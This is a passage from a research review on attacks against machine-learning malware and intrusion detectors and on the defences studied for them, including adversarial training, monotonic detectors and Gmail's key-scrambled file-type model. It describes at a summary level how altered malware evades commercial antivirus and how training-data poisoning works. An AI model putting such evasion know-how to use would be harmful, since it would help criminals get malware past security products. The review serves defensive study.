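In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber carried out the best-known bypass of a commercial product. They got known malware past Cylance's antivirus, which relied heavily on a trained model, by adding content copied from a harmless program. Ponte and colleagues note that partial knowledge of a system has been enough to attack commercial products.

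Success against an academic model is weak evidence of success against a product. Košťál and Jureček used several attack programs to alter malicious files that the 2018 EMBER classifier had detected, and 18,441 of the 18,750 files (98.4%) then got past it. But most of the ten leading antivirus products they selected resisted well. The 2018 classifier had also missed more than half of the unaltered malware, while a 2024 version detected 97.6% and was harder to fool. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still worked, and they tested the products through the VirusTotal website, where the settings may differ from those on customers' computers.

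The AMG attack evaded the EMBER classifier 54% of the time but commercial products only 2.3% of the time. Random changes to the malware evaded the products more often, 11.7% of the time. AMG had learned to exploit weaknesses in EMBER that the products did not share.

*MalGuise* did much better. Its inventors tested it on 1,000 malware samples against five products, and an improved version evaded them between 13% and 75% of the time. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested *MalGuise* and a new attack of their own on 11 products, with malware from a test set of about 20,000 files. The table compares results for the four vendors that appear in both studies, though the studies used different Microsoft products.

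| Vendor | *MalGuise*, 2024 test | *MalGuise*, 2026 test | New attack, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 32% | 6% | 75% |
| Kaspersky | 13% | 26% | 86% |
| McAfee | 52% | 30% | 89% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 19% | 82% |
| Average of all 11 products | – | 21% | 84% |

Results for *MalGuise* differ so much between the studies that no single figure for one product is very reliable. In the 2026 test, Yang and colleagues guided *MalGuise* with a trained copy of each product instead of the product's own outputs, which may have put *MalGuise* at a disadvantage. The new attack's 84% success rate is still strong evidence, because the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time against every product. Of the 48 altered programs that Yang and colleagues checked, 44 still worked. If that share holds for the rest, about 77% of attempts produced a working program that the product missed.

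The test covered only static scanning on the researchers' own computer, so the 84% is not the success rate of a complete attack on a protected computer. A customer's product may also monitor what a program does or send it to the vendor for further analysis, although Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found most detection in commercial products still comes from static checks.

To study how the layers work together, Ponte and colleagues built a detector that combines signatures, static analysis and dynamic analysis. They attacked it with altered versions of 700 malware samples. In the detector's standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Since products often store signatures on the customer's computer, it would be unwise to rely on their secrecy. Dynamic analysis rarely stopped programs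 that got past both signatures and static analysis, even though the attacks had not targeted it. It may work better in a commercial product than in this academic system.

The standard version was the most robust, but it needed at least four seconds per file on average. Ten million files a day would need more than 460 machines if each handled one file at a time. The faster versions accept a file as harmless without running it when the static model is confident enough, so an attacker has to fool only the static model to defeat the whole system.

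### The false alarm arithmetic

Most files are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. A company that scans ten million harmless files a day would get 10,000 false alarms at a rate of 0.1% and 50,000 at 0.5%.

Suppose that 1,000 malicious files arrive on the same day and the detector finds 950 of them. About 9% of its alarms are real if the false alarm rate is 0.1%, and fewer than 2% if it is 0.5%. A defence that raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.5% and catches 40 of the 50 missed files causes 1,000 extra false alarms for each additional catch. Checking all 40,000 extra alarms at five minutes each would occupy more than 400 people full time. A list of known harmless files prevents some of these alarms, but not those for new or rare programs.

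This arithmetic rules out some defences with high detection rates. *MalGuise* tested two rules for recognising its altered files, both written with full knowledge of the attack. One rule caught 97% of them but also flagged 52% of harmless programs. Both rules together caught 68% and flagged 2.95% of harmless programs, which would still mean 295,000 false alarms a day for this company.

PyPI is the main public collection of software packages for the Python programming language. According to Montaruli and colleagues, it introduced malware scanning in 2020 and ended the trial two years later because of overwhelming numbers of false positives.

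Their own detector missed more malicious releases when they set a lower limit on false alarms. Over 37 days they collected 91,949 package releases from PyPI, of which 216 were malicious. With a limit of 1% on false alarms, their best version found 83% of the malicious releases and raised about 21 false alarms a day. With a limit of 0.1%, it raised only 2.18 a day, which PyPI's volunteers could easily check, but it found only about 42% of the malicious releases, or 2.48 a day.

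An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. Yang and colleagues altered harmless programs so that nine of 11 antivirus products flagged them, with an average success rate of 81%. Users might soon switch off a product that blocked ordinary business software.

### Adversarial training on altered programs

Adversarial training for malware detectors is done as described earlier for images, except that the training examples are malicious programs that still work after the defender alters them.

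McFadden and colleagues tested an attack that adds pieces of code from harmless apps to malicious ones. They tested it on seven Android malware detectors, using a dataset of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, a tenth of them malicious. Without knowledge of the detector and with at most 20 attempts per app, the attack succeeded 79% of the time. Choosing the same kinds of change at random succeeded 59% of the time, so much of the danger comes from what an attacker can add rather than from a clever search.

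To harden the detectors, McFadden and colleagues repeated the training for 15 rounds, with a new attacker trained in each. White-box attacks, which had almost always worked before, then succeeded only 9.9% of the time. A different white-box attack, not used in training, succeeded 16.3% of the time. When they trained the detectors on that weaker attack instead, their own attack still succeeded 62% of the time. As with the image defences in 2018, a model trained against a weak attack mainly learned to resist that attack.

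The hardened detectors lost some ordinary performance. Their average F1 score in the first month of use, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 80.4 to 74.8. McFadden and colleagues calculated how each code change would affect the features but did not build and run every altered app, so some of the attacks might not work in practice.

More seriously, the defence fails against kinds of change that were missing from its training. McFadden and colleagues repeated the training with only half of the code pieces available. The attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had the same half, but 91.3% of the time when the attacker could use all of them. Image models trained against small changes fail against larger ones in the same way, but a malware detector also faces criminals who can always write new code.

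Montaruli and colleagues trained their Python detector on packages whose code they had rewritten into equivalent forms. They then used the same kinds of rewriting to make new packages aimed at the retrained detector. The table shows how much altered malware got past the detectors in the three studies. The false alarm rate in the Python study was 1%.

| Detectors | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
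|---|---|---|
| Seven for Android, known kinds of change | almost 100% | 9.9% |
| Seven for Android, new kinds of change | not tested | 91.3% |
| One for Python packages | 75.7% | 13.2% |
| Three for Windows, attacked with *MalGuise* | 97–99% | 51–83% |

In the laboratory, the Python detector found about 95% of ordinary malware with or without adversarial training. On 122,398 releases collected from PyPI over 80 days, the same type of detector found 69% of the malware with adversarial training and 68% without it. Adversarial training made it slightly better at detecting disguised packages and slightly worse at detecting the rest. When Montaruli and colleagues trained it on all the altered packages instead of a fifth of them, the detection rate fell to 41%.

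### Features that are expensive to change

If an attacker can easily add code from a harmless app, a defender can try to make such additions less useful. SecSVM, an Android detector, spreads its decision over many features so that an attacker has to change more of them. RAMDA uses only 379 features, compared with 10,000 in the standard set in the same study.

Neither SecSVM nor RAMDA gave much protection by itself. When McFadden and colleagues had a similar model to practise on, their attack succeeded 98% of the time against SecSVM and almost 100% against RAMDA, compared with 99% against an ordinary detector of the same type as SecSVM. SecSVM did help when combined with the weaker form of adversarial training, where the attack succeeded 48% of the time instead of 100%. But it started with a slightly lower F1 score than the ordinary detector, 78.7 compared with 81.7.

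A stricter approach is to build a detector whose score can never fall when an attacker adds something. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) develops this idea, which is called monotonicity. For two lists of features $x$ and $x'$,

$$x' \ge x \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x') \ge f(x)$$

Suppose an ordinary detector gives an app 3 points for sending text messages, 2 for hiding its icon and −4 for having a calendar, and raises an alarm when the total is above 2. A malicious app that sends messages and hides its icon scores 5. If the attacker adds a calendar, the score drops to 1 and the app passes. A monotonic detector never subtracts points for a feature, so nothing the attacker adds can bring the score below 5.

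The same rule causes false alarms on harmless apps. A calendar that sends reminders by text message scores −1 with the ordinary detector but 3 with the monotonic one, which flags it as malware. Raising the threshold to 4 would prevent that, but the detector would then miss malware that only sends messages. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* likewise reports that earlier monotonic models lost a significant part of their detection performance.

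A monotonic detector should withstand attacks that only add code, including the one by McFadden and colleagues, even if the attacker knows exactly how the detector works. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who rewrites or hides existing code, as Montaruli and colleagues did with Python packages.

### Certificates for sequences of bytes

Certified defences for images can also be adapted to the raw bytes of a file. One method is to cut the file into equal pieces, classify each piece separately and take the majority result. Suppose a malicious file of 1 MB is cut into 100 pieces of 10 KB, and 60 of them are classified as malware. An attacker who overwrites one continuous stretch of up to 80 KB can alter at most nine pieces. At least 51 are still classified as malware, so the detector is certain to raise the alarm.

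But a file can grow, whereas an image usually has a fixed size. An attacker who adds 210 KB of harmless content creates 21 new pieces, and "malware" loses the vote by 60 to 61. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, one older attack added, on average, more than three times the file's original size. A certificate that covers only small changes therefore doesn't cover what attackers already do. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* makes the same criticism of general defences that assume small changes.

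As with smoothing and stickers, the proof is correct but covers a kind of attack that a criminal has no reason to choose. A certificate that held for any amount of added content would be more useful, and monotonic detectors are meant to provide one.

### Frequent retraining

Malware and ordinary software both change, so a detector gets worse if nobody updates it. McFadden and colleagues followed their Android detectors for three years. In the versions with updates, they retrained each detector every month on 400 newly labelled apps. The attacks were white-box at the start but did not change afterwards.

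| Training | Average F1 over three years | Success of the fixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training once, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates that include new attacks | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates nearly doubled the F1 score but hardly affected the attack. They also removed some of the protection from adversarial training, unless each update included new examples of altered malware. The 0.6% in the last row is weaker evidence of security than the 9.9% from the earlier test, in which the attacks targeted the hardened detectors, because a real attacker would adapt to the updates too.

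Adding recent packages from PyPI to the training data also helped in the Python study, raising the detection rate from 71% to 83% while false alarms stayed at about 1%.

Daily updates to antivirus products may do little to make an attacker's knowledge out of date. Yang and colleagues' trained copies of seven products agreed with the originals on 97.5% of files at first and on 95.9% after seven months of updates. This suggests that the updates mostly added new detections and left the old ones in place. However, the test used the same files each time and did not repeat the attack on new malware.

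Retraining also gives an attacker a way to poison the training data, through the public malware collections described in the first section. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware labelled as harmless to a classifier's training data. When these samples made up 0.5% of the data, the share of altered malware that evaded the retrained classifier rose from 26% to 93%. A real attacker might not manage to get every sample mislabelled, as they did, but a company that retrains every day has little time to check the labels.

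### A defence in daily use at Gmail

Gmail scans attachments with specialised detectors, such as one for PDF documents. It chooses the detector using several methods, including Magika, a Google neural network that recognises a file's type from about 1,500 of its bytes. Nasr and colleagues, mainly from Google, found that an attacker could make Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats by changing 13 bytes in each, while keeping the files valid.

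The attack was easy because Google had published the same network it used in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues also sent one malicious PDF through the full Gmail system to their own account. This worked only under several other conditions, including that common antivirus scanners did not already recognise the file, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

Nasr and colleagues first tried known defences. Training a private version of the network from scratch reduced the attacks' success rate to 35% for changes of 10 bytes, but attackers could reverse most of that reduction by practising on several networks of their own. Adversarial training against changes of 10 bytes lowered Magika's ordinary accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. They rejected adversarial training because even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions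 of users.

Their own defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally runs for at least ten. The network learns to recognise scrambled files, but an attacker without the key cannot make an exact copy of the network to practise on. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitute networks with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a millionth of a second per file and has little effect on accuracy.

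Google deployed the defence in Gmail. Its reliance on secrecy is reasonable, since the attacker in the test knew the whole method except the key. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the deployed network and its key, or could send it a very large number of files, might still succeed. The defence also protects only the choice of detector, so malware that reaches the right detector can still try to fool it in the ways described above.

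### Intrusion detectors and their data

Research on intrusion detectors rests on weaker evidence, because much of the data is old or artificial. McCarthy and colleagues list 16 datasets in the literature. The oldest dates from 1999, before Facebook, YouTube, smartphones and most cloud services, yet researchers were still using it in 2022. A detector that does well on it has learned to find old attacks in outdated traffic.

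Newer datasets solve only part of the problem, because every network is different and keeps changing. If a company introduces a new system for video calls, a detector trained on last year's traffic may flag every call. Labels are also hard to get. Researchers who stage attacks in a laboratory know which connections are malicious, whereas the operator of a real network knows only about the attacks that someone has noticed.

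*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be less robust. Adversarial changes cut the F1 score by up to 78% for reconnaissance, in which an intruder searches a network for weak points, compared with only 0.04% for another category of intrusion. An average over all categories would hide that a detector could miss the first step of a break-in.

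*A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that the original tests of the systems it studied had used only clean traffic, with no adaptive attacker. It tested the systems against an existing attack that surrounds malicious connections with harmless-looking ones. The effect varied with the system and the dataset. The attack could not run on some of the published programs, but this is not evidence that they are robust.

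*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that few studies compare attacks, models and defences under the same conditions. It sets out to compare eight attacks, fifteen models and three defences, using recorded summaries of traffic. Published tests of a defence on a live network, against an attacker who adapts, are hard to find, so there is no good basis for stating the detection and false alarm rates an operator could expect under attack.

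### Faster repairs and busier opponents

Google could replace Magika on its own servers, which gave every Gmail user the new version at once. A carmaker that changes its sign reader has to test the whole vehicle again. Adding another layer of detection to security software also costs less than adding a lidar to a car, and the software can remove a malicious file that it missed at first, whereas a collision can't be undone.

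Malware authors also have advantages, because they can buy an antivirus product and test new files on it in private, without the road tests that an adversarial sticker needs. Yang and colleagues needed about 67 queries per file to collect data on 11 products, and none of the products limited their queries. Gmail is easier to defend because its detectors run on Google's computers, so Google can see who sends thousands of similar files.

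Malware detectors also face real attackers, which provides evidence that autonomous driving lacks. Montaruli and colleagues tested their detector on real malicious packages, but only about a quarter of the packages it found used any of the disguises in the study. A detection rate from everyday use therefore mostly reflects attackers who have not adapted to the detector, and it can fall quickly once they do.

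### Readiness of the defences

| Defence | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secret-key scrambling in Gmail | 7 | In daily service, but only its inventors have published attacks on it |
| Adversarial training for Python packages | 5 | Tested on current uploads to PyPI, and in the laboratory against new attacks of known kinds |
| Adversarial training for Android and Windows | 4 | Strong against known kinds of change on stored files, weak against new ones |
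| Layered antivirus products | 9 against known malware, 4 against adapted files | A new attack got most files past the static scanners of 11 products |
| SecSVM and RAMDA | 2 | The attack succeeded at least 98% of the time |
| Monotonic detectors | 3 | A useful guarantee against added code, but with a loss of detection |
| Certified voting over pieces of a file | 2 | An attacker can exceed the limit by making the file larger |
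| Ordinary monthly retraining | 2 | It keeps up with new malware but hardly affects evasion |
| Monthly retraining that includes new attacks | 3 | Good results, but against attacks that did not adapt |
| Defences for intrusion detectors | 3 | Recorded traffic, with little testing against adaptive attackers |

The Gmail defence is in daily use, but it is rated at level 7 rather than 9 because the published tests used 1,130 stored files and the only attacks tested were transferred from other networks. Google has not reported how the defence has done against real attackers since it went into service.

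## Why defences rarely move from papers into products

Gmail's scrambling defence is one of the few that have reached a product. In *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 415 documents from 2013 to 2023 for the British government and found no evidence that anyone had deployed the defences developed in universities. They used only public sources, so they may have missed defences that companies have not disclosed, but other studies of companies and of published code also suggest that deployment is rare. Some security researchers argue that most companies are right to do without these defences.

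### What companies say about attacks on their models

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, on behalf of Microsoft. Twenty-two of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking, healthcare and cybersecurity, so they were probably better prepared than most.

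All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their current practice, three secured their machine learning systems. One security analyst named targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware as the main threats and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

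Many of the analysts expected the algorithms in TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software for building models, to be secure against manipulation. Some organisations that rented models from cloud services expected the provider to make the models robust. A company that thinks its software or its provider already protects it from attacks has no reason to look for a defence.

The organisations also worried about different attacks from the ones researchers study most. When asked which attack would harm them most, ten chose poisoning, two chose adversarial examples and none chose physical adversarial examples such as stickers. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may be because none of the organisations made things like cars or drones. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a 2024 review by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues for the Dutch research organisation TNO, found that most published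 defences are against evasion. A company worried about poisoning would therefore have had fewer defences to choose from.

There is little newer evidence on how well companies are prepared. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cited a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. This is probably the same set of interviews as in the 2020 study, because Anderson also worked at Microsoft and, according to that study's introduction, 25 of 28 organisations (89%) lacked the right tools.

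*Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, recruited in 2023, and compared their systems with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks. Each set of assumptions matched some real systems, but research often assumed the attacker had information that is seldom available in practice. The survey covered what attackers can access, so it does not show whether companies now have more staff or better tools than in 2020.

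### Getting published code to run

A company that wants a defence usually starts with a research paper and its code. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) examined in *Landseer* how much work it takes to turn that code into a usable software component. They chose 35 papers from the previous 12 years, including defences against evasion and poisoning as well as methods for privacy, fairness and detecting stolen models.

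For each paper, they first ran the code in conditions close to the original and compared the result with the published figure, allowing a deviation of 3%. They then worked out where the method belongs in the process of building a model, and what inputs it needs and outputs it produces. Finally, they packaged the code in a container, which includes the exact versions of all the other programs it needs.

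| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Selected | 35 |
| Public code exists | 24 |
| Code works with images | 20 |
| Code runs and gives consistent results | 14 |
| Built into the system | 11 |

Landseer handles only images, and four of the methods were for tabular data, so the third row does not count against the defences. Of the 20 image methods with public code, 14 (70%) worked, some of them after small repairs. *AutoAdvExBench* had got only 46 of 211 defences (22%) to run, but it stopped after a few hours on each. Someone with enough time could probably get much of the published code working, but a product team may not have that time.

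Even code that runs may not fit into a product. One method for finding suspicious training examples produced a list of zeros and ones, so Sharma and colleagues had to add a step to remove the marked examples. Other methods assumed a fixed model design. Some methods that are supposed to only prepare a model for training also require a particular training procedure, so a company could not keep its own.

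Passing these checks is also weak evidence of security. A defence passes if running it reproduces its inventors' result, and most of the broken defences from 2017 to 2020 would pass if their code still ran.

### Defences that interfere with one another

A product faces more than one kind of attack, so its developers may need several defences. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) explains why defences can interfere with each other. For example, a company may plant a harmless backdoor in its own model as a watermark to recognise stolen copies. Adversarial training tends to suppress backdoors, so a company that adds it may lose the watermark.

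Duddu and colleagues turned this into a quick method for predicting conflicts, called Def\Con. It uses two rules:

- If both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training), they conflict when the second one changes the whole model or dataset, because this overwrites the work of the first.
- If they act at different stages, they conflict when the first relies on a weakness that the second removes, as in the watermark example.

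They compared Def\Con with a simpler rule that counts defences as compatible whenever they act at different stages. Earlier experiments had shown that five pairs of defences were compatible and three were in conflict. Def\Con identified four of the five compatible pairs and all three conflicts. The simpler rule also identified four compatible pairs, but it missed every conflict. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, was 90% for Def\Con and 40% for the simpler rule. On 30 previously untested pairs, the figures were 86% and 36%.

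Sharma and colleagues measured the effects instead of predicting them. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with more than 700 combinations of their 11 methods, and counted a change as interference if it exceeded 2%. Of the 15 pairs they compared with earlier work, 8 conflicted, including four that Def\Con had predicted would be compatible. Duddu and colleagues' own experiments had also found a conflict for one of the four, adversarial training with backdoor removal after training. The results for the other three, which include adversarial training with a method for explaining the model's decisions, contradict the earlier work. The studies used partly different techniques and images, which may explain the disagreement.

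The timing of a defence also matters. When Sharma and colleagues combined adversarial training with removing suspicious examples before training, instead of removing backdoors afterwards, both protections improved. A developer who knew only that adversarial training conflicts with backdoor defences would not know about this exception.

Eleven defences can form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three, before varying their order or settings. Def\Con helps narrow these down, but a company would still have to test the final combination on its own model. Both studies used small images. Sharma and colleagues also did not tune each defence's settings to reduce conflicts, so a careful engineer might get better results.

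### What researchers are rewarded for

An attack paper can succeed with one convincing example, whereas a defence paper has to show that many attacks fail. Testing a defence against five attacks on four networks and three datasets would involve 60 cases, some of which require a new model, and every change to the defence would mean starting again. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments to compare 16 backdoor defences, and still did not include attacks designed for a specific defence.

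The difficulty of producing good evidence may lead to weakly tested defences more often than to a shortage of them. Papers on defences are scarce in autonomous driving, where Shen and colleagues found six times as many papers with new attacks as with effective defences. This shortage does not seem to exist everywhere. In their section on industry research, Martinez del Rincon and colleagues estimate that 71% of papers propose solutions or recommendations and 29% mainly describe risks.

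The review describes several gaps between academic work and practical use. About 60% of the papers used white-box attacks, and 25% assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. Most studied only image recognition, where attacks are easy to generate. The reviewers found no evaluation in real use and only a handful of studies with realistic test facilities or simulators. They note that leading conferences expect theoretical contributions more than work on implementation. Making an old defence reliable may therefore give a researcher less to publish than inventing a new one.

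Companies could do this engineering work, but they wrote few of the papers, and large technology companies were the sole authors of only about 5%. Most of the free tools companies had released helped users find weaknesses in a model but did little to fix them.

The number of papers makes it hard to choose a defence. Brink and colleagues counted 24 papers on defences in 2014, while their broader searches found 3,848 papers for 2022 and 5,415 for 2023. They complain that researchers often present small changes to existing methods as breakthroughs and use inconsistent terms. Keeping track of the research is hard even for them. Their catalogue lists thermometer encoding as an available defence without mentioning that Athalye and colleagues had broken it in 2018, although it cites their paper when discussing another group of defences. Brink and colleagues say they did not test any of the defences.

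Some of these problems reinforce each other. Companies are reluctant to install a defence that has only worked in a laboratory, and researchers cannot show that it works elsewhere until a company installs it. Google avoided this problem because its own researchers could attack Gmail, design the defence and hand it to the Gmail team.

### The case for ordinary security

The discussion so far has assumed that companies should want these defences. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that security staff have neglected them for good reason, because real attackers use simple tactics. The paper, by researchers from universities and industry, includes three case studies from companies, one of which is the phishing detector described in the first section. The researchers want work on defences to continue, but with threat models that account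 for what an attack costs, closer collaboration with industry, and reproducible results.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors. An outsider normally cannot see such a detector's parameters or send it test queries, and the rules of network traffic limit what an attacker can change. The paper cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks require a lot of resources and achieve little in this field.

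Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and advise most companies against building robust models. They recommend cheaper measures around the model:

- **Signed training data.** A digital signature on each example and its label reveals any later change to either, which stops an attacker who tampers with stored data.
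- **Barriers to access.** If users have to register with a credit card, repeated attempts become riskier and more expensive.
- **Rules written by people.** A separate check can reject a result even when the model accepts it.
- **Regular retraining.** An attack takes time to prepare and may no longer work on the next version of the model.
- **Random audits.** Experts examine a sample of the model's decisions, which also gives the company an estimate of how often attacks occur.

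The last measure is especially useful because few companies know how often anyone attacks their models. If experts check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no attack, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of all decisions. This works only if the experts can recognise an attack.

Earlier sections described weaknesses in some of the other measures. Signatures don't help if the attacker submits a poisoned file before anyone labels and signs it, as can happen with public malware collections. Ordinary monthly retraining hardly reduced the success of a fixed attack on Android malware detectors.

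Raff and colleagues also examined eight well-known attacks that others had described as practical. In one, researchers printed a sticker to wear on a hat so that face recognition would fail. A guard would probably notice the strange sticker, and the attack worked much less well on other recognition systems. In another, a badly configured server left the training data and code of a company's face recognition service open to anyone on the internet. A robust model might have limited the damage, but it would not have prevented the exposure.

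The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also favours ordinary security. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. This suggests that a company with a limited budget should start with ordinary security. However, it is only indirect evidence about adversarial examples, because the agency was describing attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI systems, which the defences discussed here are meant to stop.

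### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues support their advice with a calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. A normal error costs $c_n$ and an error on an attacked input costs $c_a$. The two models cost the same when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; (1-A+z)\left[c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\right]$$

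The left side is the cost of errors with the ordinary model, assuming every attack fools it. The right side is the cost of errors with the robust model, assuming it does as well on attacked inputs as on others. Both assumptions favour the robust model. The best robust CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images.

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation simplifies to $z = pA$. Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. Out of 10,000 inputs, it gets 495 of the 9,900 normal ones and all 100 attacked ones wrong, for 595 errors in total. A robust model that is 94.05% accurate also makes 595 errors. A robust model is therefore worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, and few lose so little.

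The result changes greatly if an attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge is often the case. A bank can recover some of the money from a borrower it approved by mistake, but a criminal may have moved the money abroad. Solving the equation for the share of attacks at which the robust model breaks even gives

$$p = \frac{z}{z + r(A-z)}, \qquad r = \frac{c_a}{c_n}$$

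Bunzel found that robust models lose an average of 7.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and an attack does as much harm as a normal error, a robust model with that loss is worth using only if at least 8% of inputs are attacks. If an attack does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.087%, or about one input in 1,150. The choice therefore depends mostly on the rate of attacks and the damage they do, which few companies have measured.

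The calculation leaves out the computation needed to build the robust model. Raff and colleagues say this can easily be 100 to more than 1,000 times as much as ordinary training needs. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate about nine times as much per training step, although extra data and longer training add to the total. For a small model, the extra computation may be a minor expense by either estimate. The lost accuracy is harder to avoid, because it affects every user for as long as the model is in service.

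### How good the evidence on real attackers is

The argument for ordinary security relies on the fact that few attacks on machine learning models are known. But a company can report an attack only if it notices one. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on their models. The models often did not send records to the systems that security staff monitor. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found that almost no company had published information about attacks on its deployed models, and Brink and colleagues also say that little is publicly known.

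Suppose attackers fool the models of 20 companies, each company has a 10% chance of noticing, and a company that notices has a 10% chance of making the attack public. The probability that none of the 20 attacks becomes public is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. A lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

Security companies examine huge numbers of malicious files, and simple methods seem to be common there too. Of the malicious Python packages that Montaruli and colleagues found, only about a quarter used any of the disguises in their study. Raff and colleagues add that criminals have little need for machine learning because they can evade antivirus products with ready-made programs that compress or scramble malware. This evidence supports Apruzzese and colleagues' main point better than the absence of reports from companies that do not monitor their models.

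An attacker who doesn't compute gradients may still exploit a model's weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues point out that someone could change a file at random, keep the version that does best and repeat. In the antivirus tests by Košťál and Jureček, random changes worked better than an attack that had learned from an academic model. Only hiding the gradient would be useless against this kind of trial and error, but making the model itself more robust could help. "Real attackers don't compute gradients" is therefore a good argument against testing only with gradients, but a weaker one against robust models.

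Automation could also change which attacks criminals choose. AI agents can already break some published defences for a few dollars each, which removes much of the need for an expert. But the British agency's finding suggests that ordinary attacks are getting cheaper too. Suppose a break-in by phishing costs a criminal $1,000 on average and an attack on the model costs $20,000. If AI cuts both costs by 90%, the attack on the model still costs 20 times as much, and the criminal has no reason to switch. The attack on the model becomes attractive if its cost falls much faster, or if better security makes phishing much harder. A company that follows the advice to improve its ordinary security first may therefore need to give more attention to its models later.

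For some products, attackers already have good reason to target the model. Raff and colleagues consider robust models most useful when thieves have stolen a company's data or model, or when customers receive the model with the product and a determined attacker can take it apart. Their example of the second situation is Cylance's antivirus, which anyone could buy and study. They conclude that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies in that case.

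A car with its perception software on board also fits the second description, and a fleet owner cannot require people beside the road to register with a credit card. However, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down without knowing any machine learning. The case for a defence is stronger against attacks that have no such simple substitute, such as a poster that looks like street art to people but that a car's software classifies as a speed limit sign.

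## What it would take to validate a defence for critical use

Suppose a road authority has a camera above a motorway. A neural network checks the images for stopped vehicles, and when it finds one, the control system closes the lane. Someone could make the network miss a parked van by sticking a printed sheet on it. The authority is considering a defence that masks parts of the image, as PatchCleanser does, and wants to know what evidence would justify relying on it. None of the main standards and laws specifies an attack to test against and a pass mark, so the authority would have to set its own requirements.

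### Seven steps from the laboratory to the motorway

The readiness scale grades only how realistic a test is, so the steps below add an attacker. The last column gives the highest readiness level that each step could support.

| Step | Evidence that the camera's defence needs to pass | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | A written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, with outside review | 2 |
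| 2. Adaptive white-box tests | Attacks built for this defence fail on recorded footage, although they find weaknesses that the testers planted | 4 |
| 3. System-level simulation | The lane closes in time under attack, and the defence is the reason | 4 |
| 4. Real equipment | Printed sheets fail in front of the real camera by day, at night and in rain | 6 |
| 5. Independent attackers | Outside teams with full access find no attack within the threat model | 6 |
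| 6. Limited deployment | A few sites run for months with few false closures and no harmful delay | 8 |
| 7. Monitoring and retesting | The defence passes again after each update and each relevant new attack | 9 |

The threat model determines what the later results mean. For example, the attacker might want a stopped van to stay undetected for 30 seconds, know everything about the network and the defence, and be able to attach one printed sheet up to 60 centimetres square. The authority should also list the attacks it leaves out, such as covering the lens or cutting the power, so that someone else deals with them. The size limit is a judgement, and Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that researchers have not agreed on how to limit an attacker's changes even for self-driving cars.

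Fernández Llorca and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, so the developer has to trust an independent auditor with confidential code.

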